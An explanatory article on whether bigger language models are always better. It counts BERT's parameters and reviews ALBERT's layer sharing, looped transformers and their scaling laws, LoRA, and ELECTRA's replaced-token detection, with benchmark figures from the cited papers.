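# Parameter-efficient transformers and whether bigger language models are always better

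## What model size measures, and why bigger became the default

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and repeatedly updates each word's vector based on the others. The numbers the network learns in training are its parameters, and "model size" usually means how many it has. Between 2019 and 2021, while the leading models were growing several-fold each year, several research groups built transformers that used far fewer parameters, or less computation or memory, and came close to the large ones on the tests of the time. ALBERT, ELECTRA, MobileBERT and Reformer are among the best known. Judging these models requires knowing roughly where a transformer's parameters are and how much computation and memory it takes to use them.

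### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector stored in a table with one row for every vocabulary entry. It adds a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position, because nothing else in the design represents word order. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

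The first part is attention. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key (a dot product) gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The layer scales the scores down, and a function known as softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The token's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights, so that in "the bank raised its rates" the vector for "its" can draw heavily on "bank". With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d for the length of a key, the whole step is:

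Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A layer has several attention heads, which run such comparisons in parallel, each with its own small matrices. A fourth matrix combines their results.

The feed-forward part comes second and processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that makes it four times as long, applies a simple function that suppresses negative numbers, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to its original length. This part contains most of the parameters, as the count below shows.

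Attention in this form lets a token draw on the words before and after it. That suits an encoder, a model that processes a finished text to classify or score it. A decoder generates text one token at a time, feeding each new token back in as input, so a token cannot depend on words that come after it. The decoder enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax converts to a weight of zero. Vaswani and colleagues used an encoder and a decoder together. BERT is only an encoder, and OpenAI's GPT models are only decoders.

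Training usually has two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. For *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google pretrained their encoder on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a blank marker, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. This is called masked language modelling. Decoders usually learn to predict the next token instead. Neither method needs human labels. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. For a yes-or-no classification with BERT-base, the smaller of the two BERT models, it adds an output layer of only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, but it also adjusts all the existing parameters. Pretraining the larger BERT took four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, whereas anyone with the pretrained model could reproduce any of the paper's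 results within an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

### Counting the parameters of BERT-base

BERT-base has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, vectors of length 768, and 12 layers. Each layer has four attention matrices of 768 × 768. Three of them consist of the heads' smaller matrices placed side by side. The layer also has two feed-forward matrices of 768 × 3,072, each as large as the four attention matrices combined, so it holds about 12 × 768² parameters, or 7.1 million.

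| Part of BERT-base | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary table | 30,000 × 768 | 23.0 million |
| Attention, all layers | 12 × 4 × 768² | 28.3 million |
| Feed-forward, all layers | 12 × 8 × 768² | 56.6 million |
| Total | | 108.0 million |

Devlin and colleagues report 110 million parameters for BERT-base, while *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lists the same model at 108 million. Position vectors and other small items account for a little of the difference, and rounding accounts for the rest.

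The formula also works for much larger models. Doubling the number of layers doubles the number of parameters in them, and doubling the length of the vectors quadruples it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), presents GPT-3, a decoder with 96 layers and vectors of length 12,288. The formula gives 96 × 12 × 12,288², or 174 billion parameters, out of a published total of 175 billion. The vocabulary table, which holds a fifth of BERT-base's parameters, holds very few of GPT-3's by comparison.

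### Why long texts cost more than their length

This count does not depend on the length of the input, but the number of attention scores does, because the model scores each token against every token in the input. An input of 512 tokens, the longest BERT accepts, produces 512 × 512 = 262,144 scores. Doubling the length to 1,024 tokens would quadruple the number of scores to 1,048,576. *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (Fournier, Marceau Caron and Aloise, 2021) uses the term "full" for this kind of attention, in which both computation and memory grow with the square of the input length.

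These figures are for one head in one layer, and BERT-base has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so a 1,024-token text would need about 151 million scores. At four bytes each, they would take up about 600 megabytes if the training software kept them all, compared with about 430 megabytes for the model's parameters. Devlin and colleagues avoided computing and storing many of these scores by running 90 percent of BERT's pretraining steps on sequences of only 128 tokens.

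The quadratic term is relatively small for short texts, though. For n tokens with vectors of length d, a layer performs about 12nd² multiplications with its weight matrices and about 2n²d to compute the scores and average the values. The ratio of the second to the first is n/(6d). For BERT-base, this ratio is one ninth at 512 tokens and reaches one only at around 4,600 tokens. An improved attention mechanism can therefore save little computation on a text of a few paragraphs. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Efficient Transformers* that the feed-forward part alone accounts for roughly half of a transformer's computation.

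### Four things that "size" can mean

People who call a model small or light may have any of four quantities in mind.

- **Parameters** are the learned numbers, and their count stays the same whatever the input.
- **Operations** (FLOPs, for floating-point operations) are the arithmetic steps needed to train the model or to run it on a given input.
- **Memory** is the space that a device must find for the parameters and for the activations, the intermediate results that the model computes along the way; training needs further room for the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.
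- **Running time** is how long the work takes on particular hardware, either as latency (the wait for one result) or as throughput (examples per second).

Even the two kinds of running time, throughput and latency, can give different impressions of speed. A machine that processes a batch of 100 texts in one second has a throughput of 100 texts a second, but each user still waits the full second. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), which gives this example, mainly shows that rankings of models can reverse when the measure changes. It compares the standard transformer with two variants. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of layer weights, and it performs well for its parameter count but poorly for the number of operations it needs. The Switch Transformer holds many alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token through only one of them. It uses many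 parameters for its level of performance, but does very well on operations and speed.

A network that runs a single 7-million-parameter layer 12 times does as many multiplications as BERT-base does with 12 different layers. It also produces as many activations, which training has to store to work out how to adjust the weights. Fournier and colleagues note that activations typically take up most of the memory in training, so cutting parameters alone may free less memory than expected.

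Operation counts predict running time better than parameter counts do, but still not well. *The Framework Tax* (2023) points out that they ignore how many operations a processor can do at once. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) timed a mid-sized version of GPT-2 with adapters, which are small extra layers that engineers add when they fit a model to a new task. The adapters held 11 million parameters, a few percent of the model, but raised the latency for a single text of 128 tokens by 21 to 30 percent, because each adapter has to wait for the layer before it to finish. Tay and colleagues also warn that a model whose computation grows linearly with the length of the text can be slower in practice than one whose computation grows quadratically.

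### Small models and small updates

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, causes confusion because it is also called "parameter-efficient". *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) classes it under parameter-efficient fine-tuning. LoRA shrinks the change made to a model, not the model itself. Hu and colleagues freeze a pretrained weight matrix W and learn an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For one of BERT-base's 768 × 768 attention matrices, with B four columns wide and A four rows high, training adjusts 6,144 numbers, where ordinary fine-tuning would adjust 589,824.

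On GPT-3, the method cut the memory needed for fine-tuning from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. But anyone who uses the result must still load the original 350 gigabytes, as Hu and colleagues say in a footnote. Adding BA to W does not change the matrix's size or how fast it runs. ALBERT and its contemporaries aimed instead for a model that is itself smaller or needs fewer resources.

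### How bigger became the default

Most of the evidence in this period came from three English-language benchmarks. GLUE is a set of sentence-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether two are paraphrases. In SQuAD, a model must mark the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question, and the second version adds questions that the passage does not answer. RACE consists of reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese middle and high schools.

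In 2018 it was not obvious that a larger pretrained model would help on tasks with little training data. Devlin and colleagues cite one earlier group that had mixed results from adding layers, and another whose results improved when it widened its vectors from 200 to 600 numbers but not when it widened them further to 1,000. Their own model, BERT, did improve with size. BERT-large, with 24 layers and 340 million parameters, averaged 82.1 on GLUE, compared with 79.6 for BERT-base, and scored higher on every task. When the researchers trained a series of models with 3 to 24 layers, accuracy on a paraphrase task with only 3,600 training examples rose from 79.8 to 87.8 percent.

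In that comparison, every model trained for the same number of steps, and each step takes more computation in a larger model. BERT-large trained for the same four days as BERT-base, but on four times as many chips. The result is good evidence that a larger model with more computation does better, but it doesn't show how well BERT-base would have done with as much computation as BERT-large.

Nor was size the only thing that moved the scores. Devlin and colleagues had built BERT-base to match OpenAI's first GPT in size, and it beat GPT on GLUE by 4.5 points. Part of that came from more training data. But when they retrained BERT-base on the same data to read only from left to right, as GPT does, its accuracy on the paraphrase task fell by nine points, a larger loss than from cutting the model to three layers. (On GLUE's largest task, which tests inference between sentences, losing the layers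 hurt far more.)

The decoders grew faster still. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter "direct scale-up" of GPT with over ten times the parameters and data. Since both rose together, the improvement cannot be credited to size alone. By early 2020 the largest models of this kind had reached 17 billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues wrote that each increase had brought improvements. Early scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to quantities such as its size, also predicted lower error for larger models. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues tested how far the trend would go. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave them tasks purely as text, without fine-tuning. The text included no worked examples, one, or as many as fit in the model's input, typically 10 to 100. On most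 tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size, and the larger models also benefited more from the examples.

RACE was one of the exceptions. GPT-3 scored poorly on it, although a fine-tuned ALBERT with 235 million parameters had already answered 86.5 percent of the questions correctly. The comparison is hardly fair, since ALBERT had trained on the task and GPT-3 had not, but it shows how much which model is better can depend on whether one is willing to fine-tune.

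In 2019, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, Lan and colleagues asked a general question about natural language processing (NLP): "Is having better NLP models as easy as having larger models?" They said this was hard to answer because large models were running into the memory limits of the available hardware, and because the communication between chips training one model together grew in proportion to its number of parameters. So they tried to reduce the number of parameters. Their largest model had about 70 percent as many as BERT-large and scored higher on every benchmark they compared, but it took about three times as long to process the same training data.

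## Reusing the same layers: ALBERT and looped transformers

ALBERT is a version of BERT with far fewer parameters. Lan and colleagues shortened the vectors in the vocabulary table and made all the layers share one set of weights, which cut the base model from 108 million parameters to 12 million. They also replaced one of BERT's two pretraining tasks. The version that beat BERT-large was much wider than the base model, though, and took a lot of computation to run.

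### From 108 million parameters to 12 million

In BERT, the vectors in the vocabulary table are as long as the vectors inside the layers, so anyone who widens the layers widens the table too. Lan and colleagues saw no good reason for this. A table entry represents a token on its own, whereas the layers represent it in context, and most of BERT's strength comes from the context. Their model stores a shorter vector for each token and uses one extra matrix to stretch it to full length. With V for the number of vocabulary entries, E for the short length and H for the length inside the layers, V × H parameters become V × E + E × H. For the base models, with E set to 128 in ALBERT:

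- BERT-base: 30,000 × 768 = 23.0 million
- ALBERT-base: 30,000 × 128 + 128 × 768 = 3.9 million

This is a factorised embedding, which replaces one large matrix with two thin ones, much as in LoRA. The saving grows with the model's width. In the widest ALBERT, where H is 4,096, a full table would have 123 million parameters, while the factorised one has 4.4 million.

Sharing the layers accounts for about four fifths of the parameters that ALBERT-base saves over BERT-base. BERT-base has 12 layers with different weights, and each holds 7.1 million parameters. ALBERT-base stores one such layer and runs it 12 times, feeding each output back in as the next input. With the 3.9 million parameters for the vocabulary, that makes 11.0 million. Lan and colleagues list 12 million; the difference comes from rounding and small items that this count leaves out.

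Sharing parameters across layers can speed up training because the chips have far fewer parameters to synchronize, even though it does not reduce the number of multiplications. ALBERT-large has the same depth and width as BERT-large but 18 million parameters instead of 334 million, and it went through its training data 1.7 times as fast.

ALBERT also replaces one of BERT's two pretraining tasks, which does not affect the model's size. BERT learned to recover hidden words and to judge whether two passages followed one another or came from different documents. Lan and colleagues suspected that the second task was too easy, because passages from different documents usually differ in topic. ALBERT instead learns to judge whether two consecutive passages are in the right order, a task known as sentence-order prediction. A model trained on BERT's task got the order right only 52.0 percent of the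 time, about the same as guessing, while a model trained on order scored 78.9 percent on BERT's task. The change raised ALBERT-base's average test score from 79.2 to 80.1.

### What sharing costs

To measure how sharing affects accuracy, Lan and colleagues trained versions of ALBERT-base that shared only some of the weights. The scores below are averages over five tests: RACE, two versions of SQuAD and two tasks from GLUE.

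| Weights shared across layers | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 million | 81.6 |
| Attention only | 64 million | 81.7 |
| Feed-forward only | 38 million | 80.2 |
| Both | 12 million | 80.1 |

Sharing all the weights across layers lowered the score by 1.5 points, almost entirely because of the feed-forward weights. Sharing only the attention weights removed 25 million parameters without measurably lowering the score. With full-length vocabulary vectors, sharing everything lowered the score by 2.5 points and sharing only the attention weights lowered it by 0.7. One compromise is to divide the layers into groups and share weights only within each group. Smaller groups scored better but needed many more parameters, so Lan and colleagues shared everything and looked for other ways to improve accuracy.

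### The best ALBERT was expensive

They found it by making the layers wider. All models in the next table trained for 125,000 steps on the same text, and the last column shows how fast each one processed it.

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Average score | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 108 million | 82.3 | 4.7 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 334 million | 85.2 | 1.0 |
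| ALBERT-base | 12 | 768 | 12 million | 80.1 | 5.6 |
| ALBERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 18 million | 82.4 | 1.7 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 24 | 2,048 | 60 million | 85.5 | 0.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 12 | 4,096 | 235 million | 88.7 | 0.3 |

ALBERT scores lower than BERT at the same depth and width. ALBERT-large scores nearly three points below BERT-large and only matches BERT-base, which trains almost three times as fast. ALBERT-xlarge scores slightly higher than BERT-large with less than a fifth of the parameters, but trains at about 60 percent of the speed. ALBERT-xxlarge has clearly the highest score but is the slowest of the six models.

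The formula from the BERT-base count shows why. A layer of width 4,096 holds 12 × 4,096², or about 201 million parameters, which is most of ALBERT-xxlarge. The model runs that layer 12 times, so each token needs as many multiplications as in an ordinary transformer with 2.4 billion parameters in its layers. BERT-large has 302 million in its layers, an eighth as many. The slowdown was only threefold, probably because the chips multiply large matrices efficiently and had less data to exchange.

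Training both models for the same number of steps therefore gave ALBERT-xxlarge far more computation. Lan and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which BERT-large trained for 34 hours and ALBERT-xxlarge for 32. BERT-large's score rose to 87.2, while ALBERT-xxlarge scored 88.7, so more than half of the original 3.5-point lead had come from longer training. About two thirds of the remaining lead came from RACE, where ALBERT-xxlarge was 5.2 points ahead. The two models tied on the GLUE inference task.

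Even this comparison does not show that sharing caused the win, because the two models also differ in width. It lacks an unshared model of width 4,096, which would have about 2.4 billion parameters. Judging by the experiments on ALBERT-base, that model might well have scored higher still. Sharing made a very wide model small enough to train on 2019 hardware, and the accuracy probably came from the width and the extra computation it brought. Increasing the number of passes through the shared layer from 12 to 24 left ALBERT-xxlarge's score about the same.

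### From shared layers to loops

Before ALBERT, *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) reused one layer to fix a weakness of the standard transformer rather than to save parameters. Transformers failed at tasks as simple as copying a string when the string was longer than any in training. Recurrent networks, an older type of model that applies the same step repeatedly, handled such tasks easily. The Universal Transformer applies this repetition to depth, passing the whole text through the same layer several times. It beat the standard transformer on a range of algorithmic and language tasks, including English-to-German translation, where it scored 0.9 points higher on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. In ALBERT, by contrast, sharing parameters across layers on its own lowered the scores.

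Models of this kind are now known as looped transformers. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field, write the basic design as three steps:

h(0) = P(x)

h(r+1) = F(h(r)), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

y = G(h(R))

Here P turns the text x into vectors, F is the block of layers that the model reuses, R is the number of passes through F, and G turns the final vectors into a prediction. Each pass updates the vectors h using the same weights in F. In ALBERT-base, F is a single layer and R is 12. Recent models usually put several layers in F and give P and G some layers of their own, because the first and last layers of a transformer seem to be more specialised than the middle ones.

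In some looped designs the vectors settle after enough passes, but in ALBERT-large they did not. Lan and colleagues measured how far each pass moved the vectors and found that the distance fluctuated and was still well above zero after 24 passes.

Researchers can use looping to make a model deeper without adding parameters, by running the same layers more times, which increases computation. They can also keep the depth fixed and replace separate layers with repeated ones, which cuts the parameters and leaves the computation about the same. Le and colleagues warn that a benefit found in one case need not hold in the other. A 12-layer block run twice should beat the same block run once, since it does twice the computation. A harder test is to compare it with 24 separate layers, which do the same computation with twice the parameters.

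### Fewer parameters at the same depth

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. They argue that many reasoning problems need a long chain of steps but not many stored facts, so depth should matter more than the number of parameters. They first trained tiny models to add up lists of three-digit numbers without writing down intermediate results. With 32 numbers to add, a single layer run once never got the answer right. The same layer run 12 times was right 99.6 percent of the time, almost as often as a model with 12 separate layers and 12 times the parameters.

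They then trained language models of up to a billion parameters, each on 250 billion tokens. The first row of the table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The other rows give average scores on groups of tasks.

| | 24 separate layers | 12 layers run twice | 12 layers run once |
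|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.40 | 7.90 | 8.16 |
| Questions answered from memory | 11.2 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 33.9 | 30.8 | 26.9 |
| Mathematical word problems | 29.3 | 34.3 | 26.7 |
| Simple reasoning exercises | 47.5 | 51.2 | 35.7 |

The looped model and the 24-layer model had the same depth, trained on the same text and used about the same amount of computation. The looped model was worse at predicting text and recalling facts, but better at mathematics and the reasoning exercises. Half of those exercises require following a chain of assignments, such as a = 1, b = a, and the other half only require looking up a value stated directly in the text.

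The mathematics result is less reliable than it looks. Saunshi and colleagues trained four other looped models of the same effective depth, which scored between 24.8 and 29.8 on the word problems. Only one of them beat the 24-layer model, by half a point. The advantage on the reasoning exercises is more reliable, since all five looped models had it.

The benefit also probably does not come from having fewer parameters. In a further experiment, Saunshi and colleagues kept 24 separate layers but added a training penalty that pushed the weights of successive blocks towards each other. The best of these models had a perplexity of 7.38, matching the ordinary model at predicting text, and scored 36.4 on the mathematics word problems, beating the looped model. Similar layers seem to help reasoning whether or not they save memory. The researchers say the reason is still unknown.

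#### How much is a second pass worth?

The loss in perplexity turns out to be fairly predictable. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with an effective depth of 20 layers. Two layers at the start and two at the end always had their own weights. The 16 in between were either all different or consisted of an 8-layer block run twice, a 4-layer block run four times or a 2-layer block run eight times. At a given width, the models therefore did nearly the same computation for each token while their parameters fell by a factor of up to 3.2. To the results they fitted this scaling law:

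L = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

L is the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity), and D is the number of training tokens. N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, and N_rec is the number in the repeated block, which runs r times. E is a floor that no amount of training gets below, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much the extra passes help. A block run four times would be equivalent to four separate blocks if φ were 1, and the extra passes would add nothing if it were 0.

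The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A block run four times is therefore worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9, separate blocks, but takes the computation of four. In an example from Schwethelm and colleagues, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion. Each further pass adds less than the one before. Going from one pass to two adds the equivalent of 0.38 of a block, while going from four to eight adds an average of 0.18 per pass.

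With equal training computation, the looped models' loss was higher by 0.03 to 0.12, and the gap grew with the number of passes. The gap persisted in a pair of runs with about 20 times the most computation used in the main experiment, where the loss of the model with four passes was still 0.061 higher. The two perplexities of 7.40 and 7.90 correspond to a difference in loss of 0.065, so this study and that of Saunshi and colleagues broadly agree on loss. They do not yet agree on reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues saw no consistent difference on word problems or reasoning exercises beyond the variation from run to run, and they call the question unresolved. Their models had less training computation than those in the earlier study and may have been too weak for a difference to show.

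#### Making the loop work better

The exponent φ depends on how the model is trained. One common shortcut for looped models is to work out the weight adjustments from only the last few passes, which saved about 30 percent of the training computation in these experiments. The models could then train on more text with the same budget, and their loss fell. But φ dropped to 0.38, so the loop itself had become less useful, and the benefit of the extra text was hiding that decline.

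Hyper-connections, by contrast, raised φ to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues added them between the passes of the loop. An ordinary transformer carries one running vector per token from layer to layer, while a model with hyper-connections carries several in parallel and learns how to mix them. With hyper-connections, the two-pass model matched or beat the ordinary model at some budgets. But Schwethelm and colleagues did not add them to the ordinary model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from looping.

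*Hyperloop Transformers* (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026) included that control. The paper focuses on phones, which typically have 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory, so the parameter count can determine whether a model runs at all. The Hyperloop model runs its middle block three times, with four parallel vectors per token and hyper-connections after each pass. It has roughly half the parameters of an ordinary transformer of the same depth. The table gives perplexities for models of equal depth and width trained on equal amounts of text.

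| Ordinary model's size | Training tokens | Ordinary | Plain loop | Hyperloop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 238 million | 12.5 billion | 14.65 | 14.85 | 14.40 |
| 991 million | 50 billion | 10.19 | 10.02 | 9.65 |
| 2,018 million | 100 billion | 8.60 | 8.68 | 8.49 |
| 238 million | 100 billion | 12.15 | 12.56 | 12.19 |

In the first three rows, Hyperloop beats the ordinary transformer with about half the parameters. It also beats an ordinary transformer with hyper-connections in every layer, which reached a perplexity of 8.57 at the largest size. Hyperloop trained at almost the same speed as the ordinary model. It keeps its advantage when each weight is stored in four bits, a usual step in fitting a model onto a phone. This compression hurts the plain looped model more, raising its perplexity at the largest size from 8.68 to 8.97.

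In the last row, the smallest models trained on eight times as much text as before. Hyperloop's lead became a slight deficit, and the plain loop fell further behind. This may be the most relevant row for practice, because developers now routinely train small models on far more text than these had. Hyperloop still roughly matches a model 75 percent larger, which is a good result for use on a phone but weaker evidence that looping makes a better model.

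Other changes to the loop have narrowed the gap with ordinary models without closing it. In *Loo-P beyond Language*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) adjusted how strongly attention and the feed-forward part contribute on each pass. At equal depth, width and training text, their looped model reached a loss of 2.568 with 106 million parameters, compared with 2.614 for a plain loop and 2.532 for an ordinary model with 191 million. The same method did better on images. With a third fewer parameters, it beat the unshared model at reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Xu and colleagues suggest that sharing works best where each stage of a network can repeat the same kind of refinement, which may be less true when predicting words, but their experiments do not test that explanation.

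### More depth with the same parameters

When the parameter count is fixed, more passes through the same layers nearly always help up to a point, because each pass adds computation. To make such a result informative, researchers usually measure how large an ordinary model the looped one can match.

*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) reports matching models up to twice its size. The vectors in a looped model can grow out of control as the passes accumulate, and Parcae prevents this by limiting the strength of the weights that feed the original input back into the loop. According to its scaling laws, the best number of passes and the best amount of text for a model of fixed size both increase as powers of the training budget. Extra passes when the model is in use bring exponentially shrinking gains, so performance approaches a limit. These laws do not contradict φ = 0.46, because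 they describe how best to use a fixed set of parameters, while Schwethelm and colleagues measure what a model loses by having fewer.

The most ambitious results come from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run all their layers four times and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller one performed about as well as Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with almost three times the parameters. It scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (78.9 against 72.9), and on the harder MATH500 (82.4 against 59.6), but lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (67.4 against 73.2).

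To see where the advantage came from, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, each with a name and five facts such as a birth date and an employer, and measured how much the models memorised. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter, so running the same weights again does not let a model store more facts. But looping did help models use facts. On nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, a 3-layer block run four times got 92.2 percent right, while 12 separate layers got 34.8 percent with the same computation. The tasks are artificial and the models small, but Saunshi and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models. It could also explain why ALBERT lost accuracy when it shared its feed-forward weights, which make up two thirds of each layer.

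Running a looped model for more passes than it was trained with can make it worse. The smaller Ouro scored 41.2 on MMLU after one pass and 67.5 after the four it had trained with, but 64.5 after eight. A version of the larger model tuned for reasoning scored 50.3 percent on a mathematics competition with four passes and 24.3 percent with eight. Zhu and colleagues had begun training with eight passes but reduced the number to four because the loss kept spiking.

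Looping also uses memory that the parameter count does not include. When a decoder writes text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In a looped model each pass needs its own cache, so Ouro's four passes need four times as much cache memory. Zhu and colleagues found that while Ouro is writing, it can discard all but the last pass's cache with little change in GSM8K scores and a two-point drop on MATH500. When they kept only the first pass's cache, the GSM8K score fell sharply, to 18.7. The model still needs all four caches while it reads the prompt.

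### Which budget to hold equal

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that, because four passes take four times the computation, the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. That is larger than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that Ouro had roughly matched. The authors are right about computation per token. But Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, and if training computation is proportional to parameters times passes times tokens, the larger Ouro took less than a third as much in total as Qwen3-8B. The two models also learned from different texts, and Ouro's included a good deal of mathematics, code and worked solutions. The comparison therefore shows that a looped model can be very good for its size, but not how much of that is due to the loop.

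Gao and colleagues then built Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Loopie runs every layer twice before moving on to the next. It has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion of them for each token. They compared it with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. Both models trained on the same 800 billion tokens. Loopie's average score on eight benchmarks was lower at first, but it overtook the larger model's after about 600 billion tokens and stayed higher.

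Gao and colleagues call this comparison compute-matched, but they matched the models on time. They estimate that Loopie's layers do about 42 percent more arithmetic per token. Loopie still trains as fast because it stores 27 layers where the other model has 48, so it has fewer activations to hold in memory during training, and each chip can process twice as many sequences at once. For a company that pays for chips by the hour, time may well be the right thing to hold equal. However, the result depends on the hardware and software, and it is compatible with a φ well below 1. Gao and colleagues chose two passes because the second gave the largest improvement relative to its added computation, as the curve r^0.46 would also predict.

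Looped transformers can also save computation by giving some tokens fewer passes than others. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a small router that scores the tokens before each pass and lets only the highest-scoring ones continue. In a model with three passes, all tokens take the first, two thirds take the second and one third take the third, for an average of two. Attention in the later passes compares only the tokens that remain. The paper reports lower perplexity and better accuracy than ordinary transformers with more parameters, given equal training computation. The comparisons used sizes based on ordinary models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

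Their baselines without a router performed as expected from the iso-depth law. An ordinary model with 315 million parameters reached a loss of 2.782, a two-pass version with 167 million reached 2.808, and a three-pass version with 118 million reached 2.847. The router changes the outcome partly by reducing the computation per token, which allows training on more text with the same compute budget. As with the training shortcut that lowered φ to 0.38, a better loss at equal computation need not mean that each pass is more useful.

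Choosing the highest-scoring tokens is also harder when the model generates text. In training, the router can rank all the tokens in a passage, but during generation the later tokens do not exist yet, so Bae and colleagues need an additional router or training term to predict the choice without them. Ouro avoids the ranking by using a small gate that estimates after each pass whether to stop. With an average of 2.5 passes, the smaller Ouro model scored about 66 on MMLU, close to its score with all four passes.

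Skipping passes does not automatically save time, though. Text-generation software gets much of its speed from processing many tokens together along a fixed path, which is disrupted when tokens stop at different depths. Zhu and colleagues had this problem when they tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Existing tools could not generate the practice answers quickly with a variable number of passes, so the researchers tried computing all four passes and picking the stopping point afterwards. They then tried training with four passes throughout. Neither approach improved the model.

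## Learning from every token: ELECTRA

Unlike ALBERT, which saves parameters, *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) saves training computation. Masked language modelling is inefficient because BERT processes every token in a text but learns only from the 15 percent it has to recover. ELECTRA instead uses replaced-token detection, which gives the model something to predict at every token.

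### One sentence, step by step

The sentence "The nurse checked the chart before she gave the patient his evening dose" has 13 tokens if each word counts as one.

1. The training software picks about 15 percent of the tokens at random, here "checked" and "dose", and puts a blank marker in their place.
2. A small masked language model, the generator, computes a probability for every vocabulary entry at each blank, and the software draws a token from those probabilities. Suppose it draws "drew" for the first blank and "dose" for the second.
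3. The main model, the discriminator, receives "The nurse drew the chart before she gave the patient his evening dose". For each of the 13 tokens it outputs the probability that the token is original.
4. Training adjusts both networks. The right label is "replaced" for "drew" and "original" for the other twelve. That includes "dose", because the generator happened to restore the right word.
5. After pretraining, the researchers discard the generator and fine-tune the discriminator just as they would BERT.

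The discriminator has to use the rest of the sentence to detect that "drew" is a replacement. "Drew the chart" is a normal, grammatical phrase, but a nurse about to give medicine is unlikely to be drawing a chart.

The generator's loss is the usual one for masked language modelling. With m for the set of masked positions and p_G for the probability that the generator gives to the original token:

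L_G = − Σ (i in m) log p_G(x_i | masked text)

The discriminator's loss covers every position t, with D(t) for its estimate that the token there is original:

L_D = − Σ (t original) log D(t) − Σ (t replaced) log(1 − D(t))

Training minimises L_G + λ · L_D over the whole corpus, with λ set to 50. In the example, L_G has two terms and L_D has thirteen. The large λ makes up for a difference in scale, because a blind guess between two labels has a loss of log 2, or 0.7, while one among 30,000 tokens has a loss of 10.3.

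### Why the generator is small and does not try to deceive

The generator is trained only to restore the original words, and its loss, L_G, does not depend on the discriminator. Its mistakes are useful for training the discriminator, but it is not trained to make useful mistakes. The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network, except that in such a network the generator is trained to make the discriminator misclassify its output. Doing that here would require passing the discriminator's error back to the generator, and that signal cannot pass through the step that samples a single token.

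Clark and colleagues tried to work around this with reinforcement learning. The adversarial generator restored 58 percent of the masked tokens, compared with 65 percent for the ordinary one. It also put most of its probability on a single token, so its replacements had little variety. The discriminator trained with it still beat BERT but did worse than the ordinary ELECTRA.

A generator as large as the discriminator would roughly double the computation per step. When every combination of sizes trained for 500,000 steps, generators a quarter to half the discriminator's size gave the best results, even though those runs used less computation than runs with larger generators. Clark and colleagues suspect that a strong generator makes the task too hard, and that the discriminator then uses its parameters to model the generator instead of the language.

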